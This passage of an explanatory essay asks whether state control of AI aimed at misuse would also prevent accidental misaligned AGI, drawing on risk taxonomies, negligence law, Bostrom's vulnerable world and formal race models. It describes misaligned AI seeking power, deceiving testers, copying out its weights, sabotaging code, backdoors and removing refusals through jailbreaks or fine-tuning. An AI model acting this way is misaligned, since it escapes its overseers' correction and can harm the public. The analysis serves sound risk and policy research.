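# Would Government Control Aimed at AI Misuse Also Prevent Accidental Misaligned AGI?

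## The two risks and the forms of state control

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe in at least two ways. Someone could use an AI system to do harm, or a developer could build a system that pursues goals nobody intended and then fail to stop it. State control of AI means any binding government power over who builds or runs advanced systems. People who call for it often start from the danger that the wrong people will control AI. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold.

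Suppose a government learns that terrorists are trying to get hold of a model that can help design a pathogen. It takes over the country's AI laboratories, posts guards at the data centres, closes public access and locks up the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model and that anyone with a copy can run and alter. The terrorists now have a much harder job, but the researchers inside carry on training the next model, perhaps with the same methods and deadlines as before. The added security does not determine whether they will build something they cannot control. The takeover might make that less likely if the government also ends the commercial race that was hurrying them, or more likely if ministers want results faster than shareholders did.

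### Misuse, misalignment and negligence

Both risks are most serious for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Researchers define the threshold differently. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which lays out Google DeepMind's safety plans, covers systems that match the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

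Misuse occurs when a person or group deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) illustrate the motive with Aum Shinrikyo, the sect whose 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people. They fear that AI assistants will give many more people with such motives the skills to carry out a far worse attack.

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Shah and his co-authors give the example of a system that confidently gives answers it knows are wrong, and whose overseers fail to catch them. They distinguish this from a mistake, such as when an AI agent running a power grid burns out a line because it did not know the line needed maintenance. Misalignment and misuse can also overlap. For example, a misaligned system could recruit a criminal to help smuggle out its weights.

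Negligent development is building or running an AI system without taking reasonable care to prevent misalignment, though without wishing to cause harm. For example, a laboratory might catch a model deceiving its testers, fail to find out why, and still release it on schedule because a rival is about to launch.

The usual argument that a system with the wrong goals would be dangerous, and not merely useless, is that power helps it achieve nearly any goal. More money, computing capacity and access make most goals easier to reach, and being switched off makes them very hard to reach. A system that plans well therefore has a reason to gather resources, put copies of itself out of reach and keep its overseers from noticing, largely regardless of its goal and even without malice or a wish to live. For example, a system trained to maximise customers' satisfaction scores would score better if it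 controlled the survey, and better still if nobody could take the survey back. Hendrycks and colleagues make a modest version of the claim, that seeking power might be rational for an AI "in some cases". The argument applies only to systems with lasting goals and enough foresight to act on them. Errors by systems without these traits may still do damage, but not for this reason.

### Competition as a cause

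*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda, used the word "accidents" for unintended and harmful behaviour by machine-learning systems. Researchers then got into the habit of sorting AI risks into accidents and misuse. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that this habit obscures a lot, because both labels direct attention to the last step before the harm. The remedy for misuse is then to change a malicious person's motives or access, while the remedy for an accident is a more patient, competent or cautious engineer. In both cases, the analyst asks what would have happened if a single agent had behaved differently.

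In many situations, they reply, the risk would have stayed about the same. They compare it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the snow. They call this the structural perspective, and it covers effects in two directions. AI can change the situation that people face. If it helps a state track its enemy's missiles and submarines, the enemy may feel pressed to strike early, even though no AI system has malfunctioned and nobody has misused one. The situation can also change how people build AI, as in Uber's fatal self-driving crash in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned that brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside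 its competitors, and they felt they had to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

More or better engineers might have helped at Uber, but the competitive pressure would have remained. Zwetsloot and Dafoe conclude that somebody has to change the pressure itself. Legislatures, agencies and courts can do that within a country, but no such authority exists between countries. In the imagined takeover, a government that merges its laboratories can therefore end the race among them and still be racing another government.

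*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post that Jess Whittlestone co-wrote, treats structure mainly as a way of looking at any risk, rather than as a third category beside misuse and accidents. On this view, it makes little sense to ask what share of the total risk is structural, but one can ask how far competition or bad incentives contribute to a given danger. The post does allow that structure is almost the entire cause in a few scenarios, such as when competent and well-meaning firms and armies hand over control to AI systems step by step because those that refuse fall behind.

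### The quarrel over the word "accident"

Machine-learning researcher David Krueger argues in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023) that these two labels misdescribe most existential risk ("x-risk") from AI, which he considers structural, like climate change. He expects reckless and negligent deployment to be the default for any technology whose harms fall largely on other people, unless regulation prevents it. In his view, calling the outcome an accident absolves the builders, who should have known better and in some cases almost certainly did. He also rejects the label "misuse", because practically nobody wants to destroy the world. He thinks most people are somewhat selfish and will trade some risk to everyone for a large benefit to themselves.

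Several replies to Krueger's post discussed the word "accident". Rohin Shah, lead author of the DeepMind paper, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, noted that the presidential commission on the accident at Three Mile Island used the word in its name and assigned plenty of blame. Safety science supports their usage. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) groups accidents with losses and mishaps as undesired outcomes, regardless of fault, and distinguishes them from hazards, the conditions that can lead to them. But one commenter noted that people in road safety are abandoning the word because it suggests that nobody was at fault. Krueger acknowledged the strength of Shah's point but still worried that readers would conclude that developers need only be more careful, and overlook the incentives that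 push them to be less careful.

Byrnes had a better reply than the one about vocabulary. He distinguished an AGI that kills everyone against the wishes of the people who switched it on from one that kills everyone because they wanted it to. Newcomers tend to assume that talk of catastrophe means the intended kind, even after he has told them many times that it does not. Rob Bensinger, also replying, applied the same distinction to someone who tries to become dictator with an AGI but fails to align it. He classed the result as an unintended disaster, because what that person wanted no longer affects what happens.

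Krueger answered that a known side effect is not an accident. He later added that he mainly objected to the dichotomy between "accident" and "misuse", not to either word alone, and Byrnes came to agree with that objection. If two countries fight a war with AGIs and humanity dies in the crossfire, for example, neither word describes it well.

A question about state control needs Byrnes's distinction, because preventing deliberate massacres depends largely on limiting what people can obtain, while preventing unintended ones depends largely on how developers build their systems. Krueger's objection is a good reason to stop using "accident" for the harm that careless builders cause. From here on, "misuse" implies that somebody wanted the harm, "misalignment" describes what the system does, and "negligent development" describes how its builders behaved. Structural causes such as competition can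 contribute to any of them.

Negligence is a useful category because it sits between malice and bad luck, as Seb Farquhar pointed out in the same discussion. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, distinguishes four mental states. If a laboratory's model escaped control, the director acted purposely if she wanted the escape, knowingly if she was practically certain it would happen, recklessly if she was aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and went ahead regardless, and negligently if she was unaware of that risk but should have been aware of it. Under the Code, proof of recklessness also satisfies a requirement of negligence, and "negligent development" here likewise includes reckless development. The Code requires a gross departure from ordinary care because it defines crimes, but the looser civil test of reasonable care fits most regulation.

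That civil test looks at conduct rather than feelings, which helps with an objection that Bensinger raised. He warned that a researcher who is told about "recklessness risk" will notice no reckless feelings and conclude that the warning is for someone else. A developer also can't always defend its conduct by showing that everyone else does the same. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) cites a 1932 American case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Most tugboats had none, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care. *Operational Agency* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI through the standard of a "reasonable AI developer", a prudent expert in the field who acts on the available safety logs and risk assessments.

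A government can forbid carelessness, but this may not prevent an accidental misaligned AGI. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that organisations drift toward disaster without negligence or malice. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, its engineers had documented erosion of the seals on flight after flight. Each safe return made the next approval easier, until those urging caution had to prove the launch unsafe. The managers who approved it were competent and sincerely believed in it. The paper argues that AI laboratories face the same pressures, although its three case studies illustrate how drift works, not how often it ends badly. A reasonable outsider would arguably have called the launch careless whatever the managers believed, but that judgement requires a standard, and nobody has a settled standard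 for aligning an AGI. While alignment remains unsolved, a laboratory could take every precaution known at the time and still produce a misaligned system.

### Forms of state control

Governments have many ways to intervene short of a takeover, and a few that go beyond one. In rough order of reach:

1. Reporting duties oblige developers to tell the government what they are training, what their tests found and what has gone wrong.
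2. Licensing makes official permission a condition of training or releasing a model.
3. Control of chips lets a government decide who may obtain the specialised processors that training requires.
4. Soft nationalisation steers private developers through contracts, equity stakes, security rules or compulsion while leaving them in private hands; President Trump's suggestion that Washington may take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reported, belongs here.
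5. Ownership, or nationalisation proper, gives the government title to the frontier developers (the organisations that train the most capable models of their time) or direct command over them.
6. A single national project merges all of a country's frontier development into one programme under government direction.
7. An international project does the same across several countries, as in a scheme modelled on the physics laboratory CERN that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described to his staff, according to Inc. Russia, which relayed a report by The Information.

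Control with more reach is not necessarily stricter. A licensing office that can refuse a training run may constrain a laboratory more than a government shareholder who never votes. Some interventions also don't fit neatly on any rung. For example, Inc. Russia reports that in June 2026 the US government put export restrictions on Anthropic over possible vulnerabilities in its Fable model, and that the company temporarily closed access to it.

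People still disagree about how far government control should go. Ramakrishnan (2026), writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, wants government bodies or neutral experts to check that developers investigate and reduce risks before any harm occurs. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that the government should have authority to block training or releases, which would amount to licensing. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called the plan regulatory capture, with rules that startups could not afford to follow but large companies could. *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's repost of the Axios article that reported the exchange, adds that there were no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first such appeal. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes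 both central management and public ownership.

### Which risk a measure touches

Each rung of that ladder combines several measures, which affect the two risks in different ways. A shared safeguard lowers both misuse risk and misalignment risk. Monitoring is a good candidate, since Shah and colleagues rely on it to catch both users seeking dangerous capabilities and a model working against its developer. A one-sided safeguard lowers one risk and leaves the other about the same. Background checks on customers hinder terrorists but don't affect internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model inside its own organisation, often before public release. A conflicting safeguard lowers one risk and raises the other. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) fear that many alignment techniques do this, because they may make a system more useful to people who want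 to do harm with it.

Misuse also needs to be divided by whether the wrongdoer controls the system. Outsider misuse is misuse by customers, thieves or anyone else outside the body that controls the system, and insider misuse is misuse by those who control it, whether company leaders, officials or a government. Developers' definitions can leave out insider misuse. The DeepMind paper defines misuse as going against the developer's intent, so its definition would not cover a state that owned the laboratory and used its models against domestic opponents. The takeover imagined at the start was aimed at outsiders, but it also changed who the insiders are. The company needed the government's permission for certain things, and the new owner is the government itself, which grants that permission.

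## Theoretical arguments on shared and conflicting safeguards

A government that takes over its AI laboratories to keep terrorists away from their models removes some of the conditions for a misuse catastrophe. Whether this also makes an accidental misaligned AGI less likely depends on which conditions the two catastrophes share, and one can work out much of this from theory.

### What each catastrophe needs

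A catastrophe through misuse requires a model capable enough to make an attack succeed that would otherwise have failed. Someone who wants to cause the harm must get access to the model, whether as a customer, thief, employee or government minister. The model must then comply, because nobody trained it to refuse, because the attacker has found a wording that gets round its refusals (a "jailbreak"), or because the attacker has the weights and has trained the refusals away. Finally, defences in the outside world must fail. For example, a supplier fills an order for dangerous DNA, and the health authorities notice the outbreak too late.

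A misalignment catastrophe also starts with a capable model, but this model has learned goals that its developers did not intend. The developers have either missed these goals or noticed something odd and carried on. The model must also have an opportunity to act on them, such as permission to run code on the company's servers with nobody watching. The outside defences must fail in this case too.

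| Condition | Misuse | Misalignment | Do they coincide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | A model that can cause or enable a catastrophe | The same | Yes |
| A harmful aim | A person who wants the harm | Goals that nobody intended and nobody corrected | No |
| Reach | The person gets access to the model | The model gets access to servers, money or people | Partly |
| Obedience | The model does what that person wants | The model does not do what its overseers want | They are opposites |
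| Weak defences | Society fails to stop the attack | Society fails to stop the system | Mostly |

Shah and colleagues use both access controls and monitoring against misuse and misalignment because the safeguards' reach overlaps. For misalignment, they borrow from computer security and treat the AI system as an "untrusted insider", like an employee who might be a spy. Security that keeps thieves from stealing a model's weights also makes it harder for the model to send out a copy of itself, but it doesn't stop a model from quietly sabotaging software that its own engineers have asked it to write.

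If each condition has some probability given the ones above it, the risk of each catastrophe is the product of the probabilities in its column. Halving a factor that appears in both columns halves both risks, while halving the number of malicious people with access cuts only the misuse risk. In practice, an attacker who cannot get one model may turn to another. Capability also affects several rows, because a system that plans better will probably also be better at hiding its goals and finding an opening. A limit on capability may therefore reduce the misalignment risk by more than the change in its own row.

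### Sorting the measures

A compute threshold applies special duties to any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. In DNA-synthesis screening, companies that make DNA to order check both the sequence and the buyer. The last row below is included because governments may well pay for what it describes.

| Measure | Effect on misuse | Effect on misalignment | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
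| Compute thresholds | Single out the models most worth stealing or abusing | Single out the models most able to escape control | Shared, if the duties cover both risks |
| Licensing of developers | Keeps out applicants with bad motives | Helps only if applicants must show how they look for unintended goals | Shared or one-sided, depending on the conditions |
| Security of model weights | Hinders theft | Hinders a model from copying itself out, but leaves its goals alone | Shared, though stronger against misuse |
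| Customer screening | Keeps some malicious people from the model | Almost none | One-sided |
| Release approval | Holds back a model whose refusals are easy to defeat | Holds back a model that deceives its testers, but comes too late for internal deployment | Shared, with a gap |
| Limits on open weights | Stop outsiders from removing refusals, but concentrate power in fewer hands | Stop careless operators from running the model, but hamper outside safety research | Can be shared or conflicting |
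| Liability | Gives developers a reason to block dangerous customers | Gives developers a reason to test before they deploy | Shared, up to what the developer can pay |
| Incident reporting | Shows others how attackers got through | Shows others which warning signs to look for | Shared, if it covers near misses inside the laboratory |
| DNA-synthesis screening | Blocks one route to a pathogen | Blocks the same route for an AI system, which may have others | Mostly one-sided |
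| Funding for alignment research | May give wrongdoers a more obedient tool | Makes unintended goals less likely | Possibly conflicting |

For several policies, whether they address misuse, misalignment or both depends on details that a public announcement might omit. A licensing office that checks only passports and criminal records addresses misuse. If the office could also refuse a training run because the last model's test results remained unexplained, it would begin to address misalignment as well.

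Reasoning of this kind can give the direction of an effect but not its size, and whether a government takeover reduces the total risk may depend on the size. Suppose that over some period a country faces a 4% chance of catastrophe from misuse and 4% from misalignment. A takeover halves the misuse risk but raises the misalignment risk by a quarter because ministers are in a hurry. The two risks together fall from 8% to 7%. If the starting risks were instead 1% for misuse and 7% for misalignment, the same proportional effects would raise the total from 8% to 9.25%. These figures are imaginary, and reasoning about mechanisms can't supply the real ones.

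### Why vetting misses the careless developer

Suppose the government vets everyone in its new national laboratory. The director passes because she has a clean record, no debts and no foreign contacts, and has never wished anyone harm. But she believes that last week's strange test results came from a fault in the test, and she has decided to go ahead with the next training run. Even a perfect lie detector test would not reveal the problem, because the danger comes from what she believes about the system and how she acts on it, and she is sincere about both.

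Catching her mistake requires checking her conduct. For example, someone outside her chain of command could read the test logs and stop the run until she has explained them. Vetting may still help indirectly by removing a spy who would have taken the model weights to a more reckless laboratory. But even a government that screens its staff thoroughly for loyalty learns very little about whether they can align an AGI.

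*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey, but the urn may also hold a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless governments become far better at policing individuals and at solving problems between states. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

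Bostrom's best-known example is "easy nukes", a hypothetical world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would be about 8,000 such people. Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. A technology that is too dangerous in their hands creates what he calls a Type-1 vulnerability.

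Bostrom describes a Type-0 vulnerability as the limiting case of Type-1, in which the number of ill-intentioned people needed for disaster is zero. Normally responsible people look into the technology with ordinary care and mistakenly decide to use it. In 1954, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would not contribute. Twelve years earlier, the physicist Edward Teller had worried that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and calculations had correctly ruled this out. Bostrom points out that it was lucky the scientists made their mistake about the lithium rather than the atmosphere.

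An accidental misaligned AGI fits Bostrom's Type-0 only if the people involved would have gone ahead even if they were all well coordinated. Suppose the Manhattan Project's leaders had found a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere, and had tested the bomb anyway for fear that Hitler would get one first. Any resulting disaster would have been unintended, but Bostrom would blame the race at least as much as bad luck. He classes such cases as Type-2a, in which powerful actors have incentives to do something devastating. In a note, he also puts a race to build superintelligence there, since the leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing the lead to someone more reckless.

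### Which of Bostrom's remedies carry over

Policing fits Type-1 vulnerabilities best. Bostrom imagines a world in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that software monitors for signs of an attack. In a laboratory about to build a misaligned AGI by mistake, the tags would record only ordinary work. He thinks stronger domestic surveillance could even make things worse when states race each other, because the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were very good at taxing and conscripting their citizens.

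Bostrom is also less hopeful about reducing the number of malicious people. Nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation with a new technology, and the number might be one or thousands. Halving the number of attackers helps only if the number needed falls between the new total and the old one. A halving covers about 0.3 of a factor of ten, so if the uncertainty is spread roughly evenly over three to six factors of ten, it removes roughly 5 to 10% of the risk, which matches the figures Bostrom gives. Screening customers for an extremely dangerous model would run into this problem. Screening works better in the early years of a technology, when only a small group of specialists can use it and a laboratory can look closely at each applicant. It also works better against ordinary crimes, where stopping half of the criminals prevents something like half of the harm.

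Bostrom thinks one actor's decision to be more careful does almost nothing about Type-1 vulnerabilities, because terrorists would not do the same. It could help with Type-0 vulnerabilities, provided that less careful actors do not take its place. He adds that a risk assessment lowers risk only if it leads to some other measure. A national laboratory that wrote excellent reports on its models but still trained the next one on schedule would therefore not have reduced the risk.

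Restricting materials carries over better, because careless and malicious developers both need large numbers of specialised processors to train a frontier model. These processors are closer to enriched uranium than to the glass and batteries needed for easy nukes, which are so widespread that restricting them was hopeless. Differential technological development, Bostrom's term for delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, also carries over. A delay gives everyone more time to strengthen defences against attackers and to learn how to align an AGI. International control carries over too, because it is the only item on his list aimed directly at a race between governments.

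In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a blog post responding to Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson says he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage, whether with guns, germs or computer hacking. He also worries about designing policy around very unlikely extreme cases, citing the legal saying that hard cases make bad law. Bostrom had already conceded part of this, saying that the case for surveillance and global governance is only about as strong as the hypothesis is probable, and that he had left out most of the arguments against them. Hanson's objection about data applies mainly to the Type-1 scenario, though, because a steady record of small groups doing little harm would be almost no evidence about whether a well-meaning laboratory can make a catastrophic mistake.

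### The alignment tradeoff

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that making AI systems obedient lowers the risk of catastrophe from misalignment but raises the risk from misuse. They consider systems that are much better than people at practically all intellectual work, and they assume that such a system could overpower humanity if it tried. A misaligned system may well try, because power would help it reach nearly any goal. If the system is instead aligned, in the narrow sense of trying to do what its designers or users want, those people could use it to overpower humanity.

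The philosopher Simon Friederich argued in 2023 that the danger of misuse follows from the definition of alignment. A completely aligned AGI tries to do what its operators want, whatever that is. An operator who had the only such AGI could seize power covertly, or manipulate the population into welcoming him as leader. He could not do this with a badly misaligned system, because a plan with many steps requires a system that reliably follows it. So solving alignment seems to make the worst kind of misuse possible.

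Some critics reject the first half of the dilemma, that misaligned systems would try to take over. One objection is that extreme power may not serve a goal much better than moderate power, and that seizing it has downsides. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that the downsides would be small for a system so much more capable than humans, and that some goals have no natural limit. "Have fun tonight" does not require control of the planet, but "maximise pleasure" might benefit from it. Another objection is that an AGI might act on a loose bundle of learned habits rather than maximise a single goal. They answer that it would probably still be able to plan, and that training that selects for useful habits can produce power-seeking ones. They concede that misaligned systems may be less prone to take over if they have limited goals or mostly follow habits, which weakens the dilemma.

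The most obvious objection to the second half is that one could align the system with everybody. Friederich worries about people outside the group whose goals the system serves, but if that group includes every being whose interests matter morally, nobody is outside it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept this conceptual point. They conclude that alignment does not by definition imply misuse, and that how far alignment leads to misuse is an empirical question.

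In practice, they think the objection offers little protection, because alignment techniques can change a system's goals after somebody has set them well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns their preferences, and training pushes the first model towards answers that would score highly. This works just as well with raters who prefer cruelty. Constitutional AI, a variant that replaces most of the human ratings with ratings from another AI model, has the same property, and its inventors acknowledged that it could make it easier to train "pernicious systems". Somebody would also have to decide what everybody's interests are and then do the training, and in a nationalised programme that person would work for the government.

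### Users, designers and changing orders

How easily a person can misuse an aligned system depends on their access to it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish users from designers. Anyone who can prompt a model can attempt a jailbreak. A customer who may fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples, can weaken its refusals, sometimes with very little data. Anyone who holds the weights, including a thief, has the powers of a designer. They can do all of this and also use representation engineering, which changes the model's internal activity directly, for example to make it more or less honest.

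Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that alignment makes users more dangerous because training for helpfulness and honesty gives a malicious user clearer and more accurate answers. Training for harmlessness works against this, but jailbreaks exploit the conflict between these aims. More harmlessness training would make the tradeoff milder for users. It would still exist for designers, who can reverse that training, and they point out that a corporation or a government might coerce designers into doing so.

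Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also distinguish two kinds of alignment. A system is statically aligned with a group if its goals match the group's current goals and stay fixed when the group changes its mind. It is dynamically aligned if its goals change with the group's. If a government trained an AGI to carry out its policies and then lost an election, a statically aligned system would keep pursuing the old policies, which the new ministers would call misalignment. A dynamically aligned system would serve the new ministers, but it would also serve a general who overthrew them. Static alignment therefore leaves more risk of misalignment, and dynamic alignment more risk of misuse. Current methods have features of both. Training a model to follow instructions looks dynamic, while training it on a fixed set of human preferences looks static, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung leave open which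 matters more.

Alignment also comes in degrees, so a system might be aligned enough not to take over without being aligned enough to meet a would-be dictator's needs. But a system could also be obedient enough to carry out one catastrophic attack and still have goals of its own that lead to a takeover later.

### Systems that resist misuse

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider the proposal to build an AGI that refuses to help with atrocities, whoever gives the order. They think a system that was far more capable than people and had resisting misuse among its lasting goals would probably succeed most of the time. However, they doubt that developers would build one, since customers do not usually want an assistant that refuses their requests. Developers might also train the refusals badly, or someone could hide a backdoor in the model during training and use it to take control later.

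Safety researchers often want AI systems to be corrigible, which means that people can correct them or give them different goals. Corrigibility is very useful when the original goals turn out to be wrong, but it also lets overseers put the system to a new and worse use. If developers make the system resist such changes, mistakes in its original goals become harder to fix. Overseers may also be unable to tell whether a system refuses an order because the order is monstrous or because the system is misaligned. Resistance to misuse therefore conflicts with protection against misalignment, at least until someone can reliably tell the difference.

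Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think other research may avoid most of the problem. Robustness research aims to keep a model's behaviour stable when it receives unfamiliar or hostile inputs, which would make jailbreaks harder without giving anyone finer control over the model's goals. AI control research develops ways, such as monitoring, to keep even a misaligned system from doing serious damage. They suggest a programme of "worst-case AI safety" that would favour such methods. The suggestion is sensible, but they admit that they have examined only a few alignment techniques in a fast-changing field, and that the matter is "necessarily speculative". They also say that a technique that increases misuse risk may still be worth using if it reduces misalignment risk by more.

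### Measures outside the model

They are more optimistic about social and legal measures, many of which they call "uniform improvements". Their examples include slowing down a race, third-party risk assessments before deployment, clear liability, customer checks, and compulsory safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for its intended use. They see no clear reason why a measure that works well against one risk would increase the other. By contrast, methods that make a model easier to control do so for everyone who has it.

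Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung define a "uniform improvement" as a measure that lowers the risk of either misuse or misalignment without raising the other. This is weaker than the term suggests, since it covers one-sided safeguards as well as shared ones. Customer checks, for example, qualify even if they do nothing about misalignment. The hope that controls on misuse would also prevent an accidental misaligned AGI depends on the stronger claim that both risks fall, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung make a good case for that with only some of their examples. Slowing a race is the most convincing, because it gives careful people more time to work on whichever risk worries them. Risk assessments also support the stronger claim if the assessors look for unintended goals as well as dangerous answers.

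They also think that social measures have more influence over misuse than over a sudden takeover. Misuse depends on who has access, what those people want and who is watching them, and institutions can affect all of this. Once someone releases a system that can overpower humanity and intends to, no institution can restrain it. This is true almost by assumption, but it applies only after release. A regulator can act earlier, by stopping the training run or refusing permission to deploy. And if control passes to AI systems gradually, institutions have a long time to intervene.

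A ban on publishing the weights of the most powerful models looks like a shared safeguard, because it keeps those models from terrorists and also from well-meaning people who would run them carelessly. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model and remove its refusals, and the developer cannot take it back. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that publication also makes it harder to ensure that those who run the model do so in an aligned way.

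But publishing the weights also lets independent researchers with little money study a model closely, and some of them may find a sign of misalignment that the developer has missed. Keeping the weights closed leaves the model and its power in fewer hands, which makes insider misuse easier. Whether publication does more good than harm probably depends on the model. The research may outweigh the extra misuse if the model is weak, but it is hard to see how it could if the model is an AGI that could help anyone build a pathogen. The government in the imagined takeover goes further than banning publication. It closes all public access, so independent researchers can examine the model only with the government's permission.

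## Formal models of developer numbers and risk

A government that merges its AI laboratories reduces the number of organisations trying to build an AGI and changes who can access the results. Fewer people could then make a catastrophic mistake, and each of them may feel less pressure to hurry. Several formal models describe these effects. They are too simple to forecast anything, but their simplicity makes it easy to see which assumptions produce their conclusions.

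### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Its score is c − s, so caution slows it down, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

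A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill level, μ, sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is small, the teams are almost equally skilled and skimping on safety can easily decide the race.

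Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing its own safety level alone. Suppose there are n teams, and none knows any team's capability, including its own. Each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that exceeds 1. The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), which rises with both the number of teams and their enmity.

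Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2 and enmity at its maximum of 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

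Knowledge of teams' progress increases the risk because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more chances, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to skimp on safety. A rule that made laboratories publish their progress could therefore do some harm. But secrecy makes it harder for teams to trust each other enough to reach an agreement.

Adding teams can reduce the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With μ = 6 and enmity of 0.5, the risk is about 2.1% for two teams and 0.5% for five. Armstrong and his co-authors still recommend encouraging teams to merge, because splitting them up would help only in very specific situations.

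For a government considering nationalisation, the enmity between developers (e) matters as much as their number (n). When nobody knows anyone's capability, the risk depends on e multiplied by n, so five companies with enmity of 0.4 are as dangerous as two national projects with enmity of 1. A government that merges its companies because it fears what a foreign power would do with AGI may lower n while raising e.

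The model's assumptions also make a single worldwide project perfectly safe, because a team without rivals has no reason to skimp on precautions and a team that takes full precautions never fails. The model therefore covers only the danger that comes from haste, not any that would remain without it.

### Developers who mean well

A large number of developers can be dangerous even without a race, as Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show. Suppose N laboratories could each release a certain kind of model, and each wants to do so only if the release would benefit the world. In fact it would do harm. Every laboratory estimates the value of the release with some random error, and has a probability p of wrongly concluding that it is beneficial. The chance that all N hold back is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least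 one goes ahead is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

In the paper's main example, the true value of the action is −1, and the errors in the agents' estimates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One agent has about a 16% chance of going ahead by mistake, while four agents together have a chance of about 50%, even though none of them is selfish or biased towards action. The average estimate of a large group may be very accurate, but the most optimistic member decides what happens, and the most optimistic estimate gets further from the truth as the group grows. In the mid-nineteenth century, many people were in a position to introduce wild rabbits to Australia, and it happened because one of them, a grazier named Thomas Austin, thought in 1859 that a few would do little harm.

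Ending commercial competition would not lift this curse, because it doesn't depend on competition. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the agents share their evidence, or that each demand a higher expected benefit before acting alone. In one version of the model, the best threshold is 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four. The group can also give the decision to one member. An earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), considers a rule under which the tallest person decides. This removes the group's tendency to act too often, but doesn't protect against the tallest person's errors. Similarly, giving a ministry sole authority over releases would bring P back down to p, but p would now be the ministry's chance of misjudging a dangerous model.

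The unilateralist's curse can also make a group too cautious. If any of several agencies can veto a project, the most pessimistic one decides, so the group will block too many good projects.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post about the paper, objects that, by the paper's own admission, the historical record does not support the principle of conformity. This may be because, in the model, having many independent agents makes it more likely that someone will take a beneficial action after others have wrongly refused. A general rule against acting alone would lose those benefits. The argument for such a rule is much stronger when one error could be irreversible, as it could be with a misaligned AGI.

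### Where the gain from a merger runs out

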